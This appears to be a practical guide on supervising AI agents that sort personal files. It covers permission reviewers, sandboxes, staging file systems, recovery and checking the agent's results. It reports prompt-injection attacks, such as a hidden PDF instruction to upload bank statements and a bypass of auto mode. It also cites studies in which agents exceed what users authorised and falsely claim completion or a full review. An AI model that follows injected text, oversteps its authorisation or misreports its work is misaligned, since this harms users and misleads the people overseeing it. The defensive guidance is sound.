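One study used 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and only the tool's code differed. A reviewer that doesn't see that code has no basis for treating the two differently. One safety model blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and the same share of the harmless ones. A stronger model that read the whole conversation prevented much more damage, but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless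 commands.

Their own system, Caper, runs the command before deciding on it:

1. It saves the state of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and holds back the output.
3. It gives a reviewer model a short report of the files the command changed, the passwords or keys it read, and the connections it attempted.
4. If the reviewer allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

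Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as a review without the report.

The researchers tested Caper on tasks they had partly designed themselves, and none of the hidden tools was built to avoid detection. A script that waits a week before deleting anything would look harmless in the report. Caper covers only commands, so it wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting a document with a built-in editing tool. The comparison between reviewing a command's text and reviewing its effects is still convincing, because the same reviewer model needlessly blocked far fewer commands once it had the report.

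### What an automatic reviewer stops

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Since late October 2026, Anthropic has been making this the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers, so many people will use it without having chosen it. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead without review.
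2. So do changes that the agent makes to files in the project folder with its built-in tools.
3. For everything else, including commands, the reviewer gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If it wants to block an action, it considers the case again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

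The second look makes the mode bearable but less strict. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The tests used 52 dangerous actions, all real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second look could be from about 9% to 30%.

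The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action, and it keeps hostile text in a file away from the reviewer. But the reviewer also lacks useful information. For example, it may see a command to delete a folder called "photos" without the listing that shows 15,000 pictures inside.

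In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer accepted this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. "Clean up my Downloads folder" could be misread in the same way. The example instruction's ban on deleting and overwriting files helps guide both the agent and the reviewer, because both read it.

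In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with requests whose purpose was clear but whose exact target or extent wasn't. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 36.8% of all changes were edits to project files, which the reviewer never checks. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The miss rate was highest for cleaning up leftover files, at 92.9%.

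| Test | Kind of action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases | Claude did more than the user wanted | 17% missed |
| Anthropic, study with testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% missed |
| Apollo Research, for Anthropic | Attacks inserted into coding sessions | 12% missed, then 7% after improvements |
| Ji and colleagues | Overreach after ambiguous requests | 81% missed |
| Wu and colleagues | Damage hidden inside a tool | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm, against 71.6% with no approval |

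These results are compatible, as Ji and colleagues point out about their own figure and Anthropic's 17%. The reviewer does well when the danger is visible in the command, but badly when it depends on what the user meant or what a script contains. Ji and colleagues also tested an early version, which Anthropic has since improved. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the reviewer in auto mode, so Anthropic's own model might do better. All of these tests involved programming, and none measured how the reviewer handles a folder of letters and scans.

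An automatic reviewer reduces interruptions but doesn't end them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a scheduled run in Anthropic's cloud normally starts in auto mode. If the reviewer blocks too many actions, or if the user has set a rule that requires the agent to ask first, a permission prompt stays in the session until someone answers it. The run can also make changes through connectors, such as a link to an email account, if the user's rules and the reviewer allow it. A user who doesn't want the run to send any emails should leave out the mail connector.

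Cowork also asks before it permanently deletes files, even if the user has chosen to skip all other approvals. This safeguard covers deletion, so Cowork may not ask before a move that replaces one file with another of the same name.

### Sandboxes

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using the automatic reviewer in an isolated environment because the reviewer will still allow some risky actions. A sandbox provides that isolation by limiting which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. The operating system enforces these limits regardless of how a command is worded. If a sandbox contains only Downloads and has no network access, a script running in it cannot read the user's other folders or upload her files, but a faulty script can still delete everything in Downloads.

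Strict limits also block legitimate work. In the example job, the agent might need to download a program that recognises text in scans, and the sandbox could block the download. Some harnesses, including Codex, then offer to run the failed command again outside the sandbox. The user must again judge a command by its text, now without the sandbox's protection. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox was either too strict for the work or too loose to prevent the damage. They also describe how repeated requests of this kind push people to turn the sandbox off. In three of the six harnesses they compared (Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot), it was off by default.

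Running the agent in the cloud gives only some of this protection. A Cowork session can't reach the user's home network, but it can still change files in connected folders and act in connected accounts. When Claude uses screen control, no sandbox separates it from the programs on the screen. Anthropic warns that clicking a link in a permitted app can open one the user hasn't permitted.

### Staging and YoloFS

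Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can then work without asking for approval at each step, and the user reviews the result rather than the commands.

Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes for the user to review. A file system is the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files, so every command has to go through it to reach a file. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store. When the agent renames or deletes a file, YoloFS only records the change. The agent sees the folder as if the changes had taken place, while the originals stay as they were. At the end, the user gets a list of the files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. The user can accept the changes, discard them or leave them for later, but the agent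 can't accept its own changes.

YoloFS also records the state of the files in a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If the agent notices that a file has disappeared, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the whole history, so the agent can also return to a state it had abandoned.

Undoing a change doesn't help if the agent has read a password, since the text is already in the record and on the model maker's servers. YoloFS therefore has a third function, progressive permission. When a command tries to open a file that requires a decision under the rules, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user to allow or deny access to that file. The user can save the answer as a rule for future requests. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access and the run continues, which suits a user who is away.

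Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would notice hidden damage, using 11 tasks with small software projects in which a routine command also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code on its own prevented the damage in only one task, by examining the program and asking first. With YoloFS, it undid the damage in 8 of the 11. In one case, a command that was supposed to check code for faults deleted two files, and the agent recognized this as unusual and undid the deletions.

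In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes but considered them normal. For instance, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of the procedure. The user could still have rejected these changes, because YoloFS hadn't applied them to the real files. An agent that sorts tax papers into the wrong folder would probably also consider the result normal, since its decision would look reasonable to it.

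The researchers also tested 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code without reducing its success rate. Codex had equally few interruptions with an ordinary sandbox, so the advantage of YoloFS over Codex is in recovery rather than in fewer interruptions.

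Wu and colleagues later ran a version of YoloFS on their 102 tasks with hidden damage, using a different model. The agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 runs, and 35.3% of all runs ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same model with no approval. The damage remained in 33 of the 36 runs where the agent never went back. These figures exclude the user's final review, which might have caught much of the damage, but they show that an agent can't reliably judge its own commands.

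On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 programming tasks, 21.2% of the runs with YoloFS ended in harm, slightly more than the 19.7% without approval. Wu and colleagues explain that once an agent has sent a password to someone, no file system can retrieve it. The same is true of an email, a payment or a submitted form. Staging protects the example user's folder but can't help her if the agent sends a tax document to the wrong person.

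YoloFS runs only on Linux, but a Mac or Windows user can get a crude form of staging by connecting only a copy of the folder. The agent sorts the copy, and the user inspects the result and replaces the original once satisfied. This takes twice the disk space and provides no snapshots between commands.

### When a review is worth the time

A review is worthwhile if

$$p \times L \times c > r$$

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *c* is the chance that the review catches the error, and *r* is the cost of the review. If the first three are known, the formula gives the longest time a person should spend.

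Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder permanently. One such deletion in 500 is wrong, and rebuilding the contents would take ten hours, or 36,000 seconds. Even a perfect review is then worth at most

$$\frac{1}{500} \times 36{,}000 \text{ s} \times 1 = 72 \text{ s}$$

A wrong file name is more likely but does far less damage. If one rename in 50 is wrong and takes 30 seconds to reverse, a perfect review saves an average of 0.6 seconds per rename, which is less time than it takes to read the prompt. The table adds two more cases, again with invented chances and losses. Its last column uses 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught.

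| Action | Chance of error | Loss | Worthwhile review if it catches everything | If it catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder permanently | 1 in 500 | 10 hours | 72 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Delete it when a good copy exists | 1 in 500 | 5 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Rename a file | 1 in 50 | 30 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Email tax papers to someone | 1 in 500 | 100 hours | 12 minutes | 98 seconds |

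The user can rarely know these chances, and a loss such as a lost family photograph can't be measured in hours. But even rough guesses are enough to show that the email needs more checking than the rename. A copy of the folder protects the user more than any number of prompts, because it reduces the loss from hours to minutes. A copy can't undo a sent email, so every email is worth checking carefully before it goes out.

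A user's chance of catching an error depends on what she sees and how often she has to look. A table that lists every file's old and new location shows her what will happen to the files, whereas a command may not. Each unnecessary prompt also makes her less likely to catch an error at the next one. If the testers' catch rate falls from 17% to 5% during a session, the time worth spending on reviewing the deletion falls from 12 seconds to under 4. A user who turns off prompts for renames may therefore catch more bad deletions.

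Many small actions can also amount to one large decision. The agent may rename 2,000 files with a single script, and if the script is faulty, the damage could take an hour to repair. If one script in 20 is faulty, a review that catches every fault would save an average of three minutes per script. If a log allows another script to reverse the renames in a minute, the average saving falls to three seconds.

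When a user is away, a review makes the agent wait for her, and nothing in the table is worth hours of delay. She should review the plan before she leaves, let the agent make reversible changes while she is out, and leave actions like sending emails until she is back.

### Prompt injection

Besides the agent's own mistakes, another danger is prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in a file, message or web page and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. This can happen because the model receives the user's instructions and the file's contents as text in the same record. For example, a PDF in the Downloads folder might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, to upload every bank statement to a certain address. A person wouldn't see it, but a program that extracts the PDF's text would pass it on to the model.

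According to Anthropic, a prompt injection attack requires an agent that both reads content from outside the user's trusted sources and can take actions that harm the user. The risk therefore depends on the agent's permissions as well as on how well the model resists such attacks. If the agent can read anything but can't send, pay, delete or overwrite, an attacker has little to gain. An agent with wide permissions is also fairly safe from prompt injection if it reads only files that the user wrote.

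In the example job, the agent has to read untrusted content, because anyone could have made the files in a Downloads folder. The user therefore has to limit what the agent can do. In Cowork, turning off network access doesn't cover web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or connectors, so she has to restrict these separately. An attacker could still make the agent damage files in the folder itself, so she also needs the copy.

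Newer models resist many attacks. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks for Anthropic, ten times each. All aimed at serious harm, such as stealing data or money.

| Model and permission mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models, all approvals skipped | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
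| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Automatic review reduced successful attacks on Codex by about two thirds. The Claude model itself stopped nearly all attacks, so the permission mode could add little protection.

Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The testers also prepared the attacks in advance with an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a prepared web page and a ZIP file to get Claude Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code. His sample was small and nobody has independently confirmed the result, but it is a reason not to read 0% as immunity.

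An agent can also run into danger without any hidden instructions. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave computer-using agents 300 tasks with innocent instructions. In some tasks, the danger came from what the agent encountered, such as a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In others, it came from the work itself, such as forwarding a document that contained passwords.

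Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm in 73.0% of the tasks, and most of the other agents did harm in over 90%. When a second model divided the work into subtasks for Sonnet, the figure rose as high as 92.7%, probably because Sonnet couldn't tell from a harmless-looking subtask what the whole job would do. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to ask openly for harm, the agents did much less of it. The models had learned to refuse bad requests, mostly within the first few steps, but seldom stopped once a normal job had turned dangerous.

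These figures overstate the everyday risk, since every task contained a trap and a task counted as harmful if any of three runs went wrong. The models date from 2025, and within that generation Claude 4.5 Opus already did clearly better than Sonnet. The study still gives the user a reason to limit what the agent can reach, because an agent that doesn't have her bank password can't type it into a fake login page.

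In January 2026, security researchers reported that prompt injection could make Cowork leak a user's files. Anthropic's safety guide advises users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents, which, taken literally, rules out the search for tax documents. Elsewhere, the guide is more flexible and suggests manual approval for tasks that involve sensitive files, but then the user has to stay to approve the agent's actions.

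### Permissions for the example job

One solution is to split the job by the access each part needs. To sort the files, the agent needs to read all of them but doesn't need to contact anyone. The user therefore connects only a copy of her Downloads folder, removes the connectors for mail and cloud storage, turns off web access and screen control, and leaves the automatic reviewer on. The text of her tax papers still goes to the model's maker, and if she doesn't accept that, she shouldn't use a cloud-hosted agent for them.

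She should stay for the trial run on 20 files. It will trigger many of the same prompts as the full run, so she can answer them or change a setting before she leaves. If a command needs approval to run outside the sandbox, she can have the agent use another method or leave the files that require it for later.

She has the agent email the documents to Henderson in a separate run. This time it needs the mail connector, but it only has to read the "Tax 2025" folder, whose contents she has already checked. She sets the harness to require her approval before it sends anything. When the prompt appears, she checks the address against one of Henderson's letters and opens the attachments. This takes a few minutes, well under the twelve worth spending on checking such an email.

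## Checking the result and undoing damage

Suppose the user comes home to this message: "I sorted all 2,000 files and put 40 tax documents in 'Tax 2025'. I checked every folder and no files are missing." All of this may be true, but the agent wrote the message from the same record it used to sort the files, so one mistake can affect the sorting, the check and the report. If the agent mistook a property tax bill for an ordinary letter and put it in "Letters", it will treat the bill as correctly filed when it checks that folder, and report that everything is in order.

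Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, describe a similar case. An agent editing a document made wrong assumptions about the required style. It carried out its plan correctly and its behaviour looked normal, but the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. Given the right content, the same agent scored 0.99.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, followed ten agents through command-line tasks, reconstructed the first complete solution in each run and graded it. The agents checked that solution in 99.5% of runs but detected only 61% of the wrong solutions. They were right 93% of the time when they found an error, but when they found none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. Self-checks are still worth having because the agents repaired about half of the errors they correctly detected.

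An agent's final report is usually reliable when it admits a problem, but a report of success is worth checking. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, found nine final reports with claims that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

### How often agents claim too much

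Kumar and colleagues studied an agent built on qwen3.7-plus that fully completed 290 of 361 short desktop tasks. It claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures and admitted failure in none. About 81% of its success claims were true, but it completed 80% of all tasks, so knowing that it had claimed success barely helped a user judge whether a task was done.

During failed runs, the agent often expressed doubts, such as "Wait, I've been going in circles", but left them out of its report. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so an unusually long run is worth checking, although some failed runs were short and contained no such doubts.

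Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a task closer to the example job. They had twelve models review collections of files, such as a software team's backlog or a set of mathematical proofs, and compared each report with the record of the run. A file counted as read if the agent had received a single line found only in that file. Even by that standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

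| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs that claimed a full review | Incomplete runs that didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% |

When agents wrongly reported a full review, they missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% when they covered every file. Helper agents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

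These rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because the researchers chose large collections with scattered faults after simpler ones had failed to produce the behaviour reliably. But the instructions had asked the agents to state what they covered, so asking an agent for a list of unopened files isn't enough. If the user can export the record of the run, a script can search it for each file name. A command that reads a whole folder may not name the files, so a missing name is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that the agent skipped the file.

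*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of 435 reports from real programming work. Many such claims accompany work the agent really did. One agent created four new to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it was 10. Another kept only a summary line from a checking program's output and reported "All clean", although that line didn't show whether the program had found errors. The user should therefore look at the full output of a check herself.

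*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation failures that users had described, found that 10.3% involved an agent claiming to have done something it hadn't. One user found out only later that the agent had failed to update one of 15 files.

Newer models may report failure more accurately. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot control, GPT-6 Astra reported success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, compared with 34.2% and 26.8% for two systems using Opus models. However, Astra failed only 20 times, and moving objects with a robot arm is very different from sorting letters.

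### When the check is wrong

Checks can also fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the grading program had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One task, for example, asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Another 3.3% remained unclear.

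The other 122 runs were genuine failures. The researchers assigned each one to the earliest error that made the run fail.

| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning and understanding the task | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution, such as clicking the wrong button | 17 | 13.9% |
| Ambiguous | 8 | 6.6% |
| Other | 6 | 4.9% |

In the largest group, 36 runs, the agent repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen still showed "No Results". Many of the runs came from older models, so the shares may differ today. Causes were also hard to judge, and the two models that labelled the runs agreed only moderately.

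A check can be wrong, so if one fails, it is worth investigating before having the agent "repair" anything. If the file count is one too low, the agent may have lost a file, or only one of the two counts may have included a hidden file. The user can test a checking script by deleting one file from a spare copy of the folder and running the script on that copy. If the script doesn't report the missing file, it is faulty.

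Dong and colleagues didn't examine any runs the benchmarks had marked as successes, so their audit can't show how often a grading program passes bad work. Passing bad work is the more dangerous error for the user, who has no reason to look further once a check has passed. It helps to use checks that fail in different ways.

### Five checks, cheapest first

The costs below are rough estimates for the example folder.

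| Check | Cost | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the manifests | About a minute | Lost, changed and added files | Files in the wrong folder |
| Account for every difference | A minute or two for each | Which differences are damage | Files in the wrong folder |
| Open a random sample | 8 minutes for 50 files | Common sorting errors | Rare errors |
| Repeat the search by another method | A few dollars, plus time to look at new finds | Overlooked tax documents | Documents that neither method can recognise |
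| Have a second model review the evidence | A few dollars, plus 20 minutes to check its findings | Unsupported claims and unrequested changes | Errors it shares with the first model |

The user made a manifest before the run, so she only needs to make another and compare the two. She should run the comparison herself, or at least open its output, because the agent's summary of it may be wrong. The paths and checksums show what to do about each difference:

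| Difference | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same checksum, new path | The agent moved or renamed the file | Compare the path with the approved plan |
| New checksum, same path | Someone edited or overwrote the file | Open it next to the old copy |
| Checksum missing, old path empty | The file is gone, or the agent moved it and then changed it | Look for it in the log, then restore it from the copy |
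| New checksum, new path | The agent created the file, or moved and changed an old one | Open it |
| Fewer files with the same checksum | A duplicate is gone | Check whether another folder needed it |

Suppose three of the 2,000 original checksums are missing. Two belong to bank statements that the agent overwrote, and the third to a spreadsheet that the user opened and saved after the run. She restores the statements and leaves the spreadsheet alone. Explaining all three matters because a user who finds the spreadsheet first might assume the other two differences are harmless too.

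### How many files to open

To find sorting errors, which the manifests can't show, someone has to look at files. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 are in the wrong folder and the user opens 50 at random. The chance that she finds at least one of the 20 is

$$1-\binom{1980}{50}\Big/\binom{2000}{50}\approx 40\%$$

The fraction is the chance that all 50 files come from the 1,980 that are in the right place. To raise the chance of finding an error to 95%, she would have to open about 280 files, which would take about 47 minutes at ten seconds each.

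| Files in the wrong folder | Chance of finding one with 50 files | With 280 files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 14% |
| 5 | 12% | 53% |
| 20 | 40% | 95% |
| 100 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

Checking a sample is a good way to find common errors, and finding one error often leads to the rest. If she finds a misfiled scan, the agent may have sorted every scan by its name, so she should check the other scans next instead of opening more files at random. But even if all 50 sampled files are in the right place, as many as 115 others could still be misfiled, at the usual 95% confidence level.

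Checking a sample is a poor way to find rare but severe errors. If the agent has destroyed one irreplaceable photograph, the user would have to check 1,900 of the original files to have a 95% chance of noticing. She would also have to choose them from the first manifest, because a sample of the remaining files can't include the destroyed one. Comparing the manifests covers every file and finds the loss in a minute.

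A program should choose the sample, since the agent might favour files it has already opened. The user can also check more thoroughly where an error would do more harm. She should open all 40 files in "Tax 2025", which takes under seven minutes. If ten more tax documents are among the 420 files in "Letters", a sample of 50 from that folder has a 72% chance of including at least one, compared with 22% for a sample of 50 from all 2,000 files.

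### Searching again

Checking even 50 letters may not turn up a missing tax document, so a second search is a better check for the tax folder. That search should use a different method and start in a new session, so that the record doesn't contain the first agent's conclusions.

The agent should run the second search on the untouched copy of the original folder, because a folder called "Tax 2025" in the sorted version would reveal which documents had already been identified. The copy also lets the user judge the second search by how many of the known documents it finds. If it finds 36 of the 40 known documents and nothing new, she has some reason to think the list is nearly complete. If it finds only 10 of the 40, its failure to find new ones is weak evidence that the list is complete.

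### Review by a second model

A second model can compare the report with the evidence, but how much it catches depends heavily on the prompt. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the runs. It found 59.7% of the unfaithful claims when asked "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" and 87.0%, with fewer false alarms, when given a checklist based on common types of false claim. The checklist came from the same collection of conversations as the test reports, so it might help less with other kinds of work.

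*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports much worse results. Advani had five models judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success, and the best result came from a test that removed the agent's closing message. These judges were older than Astra, which may explain part of the difference.

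One screenshot isn't enough evidence either. A model that judged desktop runs from a single screenshot did no better than chance in the tests by Kumar and colleagues.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a more careful reviewer for web tasks:

1. A model writes the criteria for success from the task alone, before it receives anything about the run. Otherwise, it tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did.
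2. It selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
3. It scores the run, and where a screenshot contradicts the agent's claims, the screenshot counts.
4. It looks separately for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.

This reviewer wrongly accepted 1–8% of failed runs, while two older ones accepted at least 22% and at least 45%. It agreed with human reviewers about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

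The user can borrow most of this method. She first gives a second model only her original instruction and asks for a list of things that must be true if the agent followed it. Then she provides the two manifests, the log of moves and read-only access to the files, and writes:

> Check each item on your list against the manifests, the log and the files. Don't treat anything the agent wrote about its own work as evidence. For each item, name the file or log entry that supports your answer, or write "not shown". Then list every change that the instruction didn't ask for. Don't change any files.

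Findings are quick to check when each answer must cite a file or log entry. Some will probably be false alarms. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the reviewer flagged one file because nobody had looked at it after an installation, though the installation had almost certainly created it.

A review is less useful if the second model makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or share an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even in a fresh session where they weren't told which model had written the answer.

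Choosing a model from another company to review the work probably helps. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as reviewers, and their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But the other company then also receives the text of the user's tax papers.

Two unrelated models can still make the same mistake if they work from the same incomplete evidence. If both receive only the text extracted from the PDFs, neither can recognise a scanned wage statement, so the reviewer needs the page images. Both models may also misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. For example, they might take "2025 tax documents" to mean documents dated 2025 and leave out a wage statement for 2025 that the employer issued in January 2026. A third model wouldn't help here,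 so the user has to define the term.

### Getting files back

Zhong and colleagues report that after one loss, an agent told its user that recovery would require "whatever backups you have". If the product staged the changes, the user can reject them. Otherwise, she can look in several places, each of which covers different kinds of damage.

| Source | What it can restore | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
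| Trash or Recycle Bin | Files deleted in the usual way | The agent deleted them by command, or someone emptied the Trash |
| Version history | Earlier versions of an edited or overwritten file | The program or service kept no versions of it |
| Snapshot | The disk or folder as it was at one moment | The snapshot is too recent, the computer removed it to free space, or the disk itself failed |
| Deleted files in cloud storage | Files that disappeared from every synchronised device | The retention period has ended |
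| Separate backup | Everything in the folder when the user made the backup | The backup is too old, or a later one replaced it after the damage |

A synchronised folder does not protect files against bad edits or deletions. If the agent empties a document, the service sends the empty version to the user's other devices. A separate backup keeps the earlier version because nothing updates it automatically. The safest place for the backup is a disk that the user unplugs before the run, since an agent with access to it can damage it too.

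Checking is urgent because services keep deleted files for only a limited time. In the photo case, NDTV reported a limit of 30 days for iCloud's recovery feature. If an agent deletes a wage statement on 1 March and the user doesn't notice until she prepares her tax return on 10 April, a 30-day limit will already have passed. Retention periods differ between services and sometimes between subscriptions, so she should look hers up before the run and compare the manifests on the day it ends.

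### After a loss

The order of the first steps matters, because a hasty repair can destroy what is left.

1. **Stop the agent.** The user stops the task, quits the desktop bridge and pauses any scheduled runs. She shouldn't ask the agent to repair the damage yet, because new files can overwrite deleted data that a recovery program might still have found. For the same reason, she should use the affected disk as little as possible. Recovery programs often fail on modern solid-state disks, though, because these may erase deleted data soon afterwards.
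2. **Pause synchronisation on every device.** If a second laptop has been off since before the run, it may still have the old files. She can start it without an internet connection and copy them to an external disk.
3. **Preserve the log.** She copies the record of the run, the script's log and both manifests to another disk. If the agent worked on a temporary cloud computer, she should download its files before closing the session, which may delete them.
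4. **Restore to a separate place.** She restores the backup to a new folder, preferably on another disk, and compares its checksums with the first manifest. Then she copies back only the missing or damaged files. Restoring over the existing folder could replace good files with older versions, such as a donation list that she has updated since the backup.

If the agent only put files in the wrong folders, she doesn't need the backup. A script can reverse the moves in the log, starting with the last one. The order matters when one file took over another's old name. If the agent renamed "return.pdf" to "return_old.pdf" and then "return_new.pdf" to "return.pdf", the script has to change "return.pdf" back to "return_new.pdf" first. The script also needs the same safeguards as the one that made the moves.

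Some effects remain after the user has restored every file. If the agent revealed a password, she has to change it and log out of all open sessions. She may get a mistaken payment refunded and can usually correct a tax return, but the bank and the tax office will still have records of the original payment and return. If the agent emailed her tax papers to the wrong person, she can ask that person to delete them, but she can't check whether they did.
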